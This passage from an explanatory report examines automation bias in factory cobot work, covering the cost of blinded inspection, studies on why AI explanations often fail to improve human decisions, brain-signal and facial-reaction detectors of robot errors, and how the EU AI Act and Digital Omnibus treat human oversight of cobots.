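Whether €88 is a lot depends on what an escaped defect costs. It is probably a lot for a keyboard but trivial for a pacemaker. The visible check costs about €126 for each defect it finds, so a company that considers it worth paying for should also be willing to pay for blinding, unless blinding adds more than about three seconds per board.

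Blinding achieves less when the robot is better. If the robot found 99% of defects, each additional defect caught through blinding would cost about €440. If the robot deteriorated and found only 80%, the cost would fall to about €22. A company that checks a very good robot blind is therefore paying mainly for protection in case the robot gets worse.

Blinding also makes that day easier to notice. In the example, a blinded inspector finds about 170 of the 200 defects. If the two checks are independent, the robot will have marked about 95% of those 170, which is its true detection rate. An inspector who sees the marks can't provide this estimate, because the marks influence what they find. The less carefully they look, the better the robot seems. If some defects are hard for both the inspector and the robot to detect, even the blinded estimate will be too high.

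A factory could save money by hiding the marks on only a random tenth of the boards. In this example, that would take about half an hour, but it would yield only about 17 defects per 10,000 boards, so the factory would notice a drop in the robot's performance only if the drop was large or after many batches. The example also leaves out false alarms. Blinded pairs raised more of them than people working alone, and settling them would take additional time.

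### Why explanations often fail

Romeo and Conti found that explanations of a machine's output made systems more acceptable to users but were often not enough to improve decisions. Designers often hope that such explanations will help people catch the machine's mistakes.

According to Vered and co-workers, people may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and feel less need to question it. Cecil and co-workers studied 1,403 people in a personnel-selection task and found that explanations did not prevent the harm from wrong advice, partly because complex ones were hard to process. Simplifying explanations also carries risk. In a study by Jacobs and co-workers, 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with an AI's help, and the explanations with the least information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.

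An explanation can also direct attention away from an error. In the mammogram experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and co-workers, heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The result was better at the Siemens factory, where a heatmap stopped workers from overruling an AI that was usually right. In both cases, the heatmap may have made people follow the AI more often.

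In experiments by Vasconcelos and co-workers, 731 people solving mazes weighed the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. An explanation reduced over-reliance only when it made a difficult check easier. In terms of the checking formula, an explanation has to reduce the effort of a check to help.

Most explanations a cobot could give would fail this test. If its program lists the wrong key, the cobot could truthfully report that it followed the program, but that would not help the worker find the mistake. A picture of the correct key beside the one delivered would help more because it comes from a separate source. Dikmen and Burns found some support for this approach in a study of 40 students evaluating loans. Those who received background knowledge about lending relied less on an AI's wrong predictions.

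Romeo and Conti conclude that user engagement is "the most feasible and impactful point of intervention". They cite Kupfer and co-workers, who found that people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. However, careful people may both check more and decide better, so this does not prove that making people check more would improve their decisions. In the same experiment, condensing the information into a single score reduced checking without making decisions worse. Checking also helps only if people think about what they see, and some students in the life-support experiments did not.

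### Detecting errors from the worker's reactions

Some researchers want robots to learn about their own mistakes from the people who notice them. When someone perceives an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical signal, called an error-related potential, without any deliberate action on their part. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this signal, which dips about 80 milliseconds after the error and then rises within half a second.

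*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies of this method. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure came from only two people, who supervised a robot choosing where to drill. The highest came from experiments in which a robot arm learned what people's gestures meant. In the study closest to factory work, a UR10 arm crushed an object, dropped it or moved unexpectedly during assembly. The researchers analysed the brain recordings afterwards to see whether the signals could have triggered an emergency stop.

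Robots made mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials in most of these studies. If mistakes were much rarer, false alarms would outnumber correct ones. Suppose a cobot delivers 1,000 keys, ten of them wrong, and a detector classifies 87.2% of both right and wrong keys correctly. Even if the worker notices every error, the system will raise about nine correct alarms and 127 false ones.

Cameras can help detect a robot's errors from people's facial reactions, without electrodes. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had 23 people teach a Kinova robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. The arm then dropped a box, and software tracked the movements of 17 facial muscle groups. The software detected the error from the reactions of all 19 people whose data the researchers used to develop it, on average about three seconds after the box began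 to fall. When five new people watched the arm sort pipes and joints, the software missed four of the 15 errors. It also raised a false alarm roughly every two to four minutes, because it could not distinguish a reaction to a mistake from relief that the robot had got something right.

All 23 of the original people noticed the error, but two showed no visible reaction, and the software failed to detect the error in both cases. A face detector therefore works only if a person notices the error and visibly reacts to it.

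Automation bias often keeps workers from noticing errors. A worker who fits a wrong key without looking at it does not react to the mistake, so a camera or electrode that monitors the worker's reactions cannot detect it. The conditions that make people miss errors also weaken the brain signal that electrodes measure. In one study that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their brain response to unexpected stops was weaker when the arithmetic was harder. In another, the response weakened as some participants became bored.

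The method could be more useful against deference, because a worker who knowingly fits a key that doesn't match has registered the error. A system that detected the worker's doubt could pause the robot and prompt the worker to check. None of the studies seems to have tested this, and the worker would have to wear a cap of electrodes or have a camera pointed at their face all day. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It is debatable whether the ban covers software that looks only for signs of a robot error.

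### What EU law requires

The AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

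As of December 2026, Article 14 does not apply directly to cobots as machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 is not among the few articles that still cover high-risk AI in such products, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

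The Machinery Regulation governs the safety of the robot itself, with or without AI. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027, and until then the older Machinery Directive covers new cobots. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The consequences differ by type of cobot:

| What the cobot does | Machinery safety rules | Duty concerning automation bias |
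|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed program | Yes | None under the AI Act |
| Uses AI only to pick parts or check ordinary product quality | Yes | Probably none, because the AI has no safety function |
| Uses AI to detect people and stop the arm | Yes | None directly; equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |

The second row reflects the European Union's definition of a safety function in the new regulation. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve solely for automation, or for quality control unrelated to safety, do not count. A cobot that picks keys or checks circuit boards for scratches would therefore usually fall outside the high-risk category. So even the future rules will mostly cover errors that could injure someone, not the wrong parts that cobot workers are more likely to let through.

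Article 14 may still apply in the factory, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. The rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. If a factory used AI to score how well workers caught planted faults, the manager who relied on those scores would be the person Article 14 is meant to protect from automation bias.

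Trade unions object to the gap until 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian, so the driver has to brake. (A driver who had learned to leave braking to the AI might not react in time.) They fear that the replacement rules will be weaker. Supporters of the change wanted to avoid duplication. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but only one of those for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

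The future machinery rules may also overlook the employer's role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the AI Act provisions that those rules must reflect. The list includes the section containing Article 14 but omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent people with the necessary support. Yet the employer decides how fast the line runs and how much other work the person overseeing it has. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 on the same grounds, because it puts the duty on the provider although many causes of automation bias lie in the workplace.

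Requiring providers to make people aware of the bias does not remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this requirement as a duty to give notice, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. The gauge experiment, which included a warning, suggests that this might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it should demand measures that reduce the bias, based on current research. They also see a risk of overcorrection if a provider complies by having the system cast doubt on its own output, since the employer would bear the loss when people rejected correct results.

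It would be difficult to prove that a provider had failed in this duty, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single mistake rarely demonstrates bias, and that in areas such as hiring, people may not agree on what the right decision was. Such disagreement would rarely arise at a keyboard bench, where the worker checks whether a key matches the order. A factory that regularly planted wrong keys would also have a record of many decisions, and could show how often its workers caught the errors rather than that they had read a warning.
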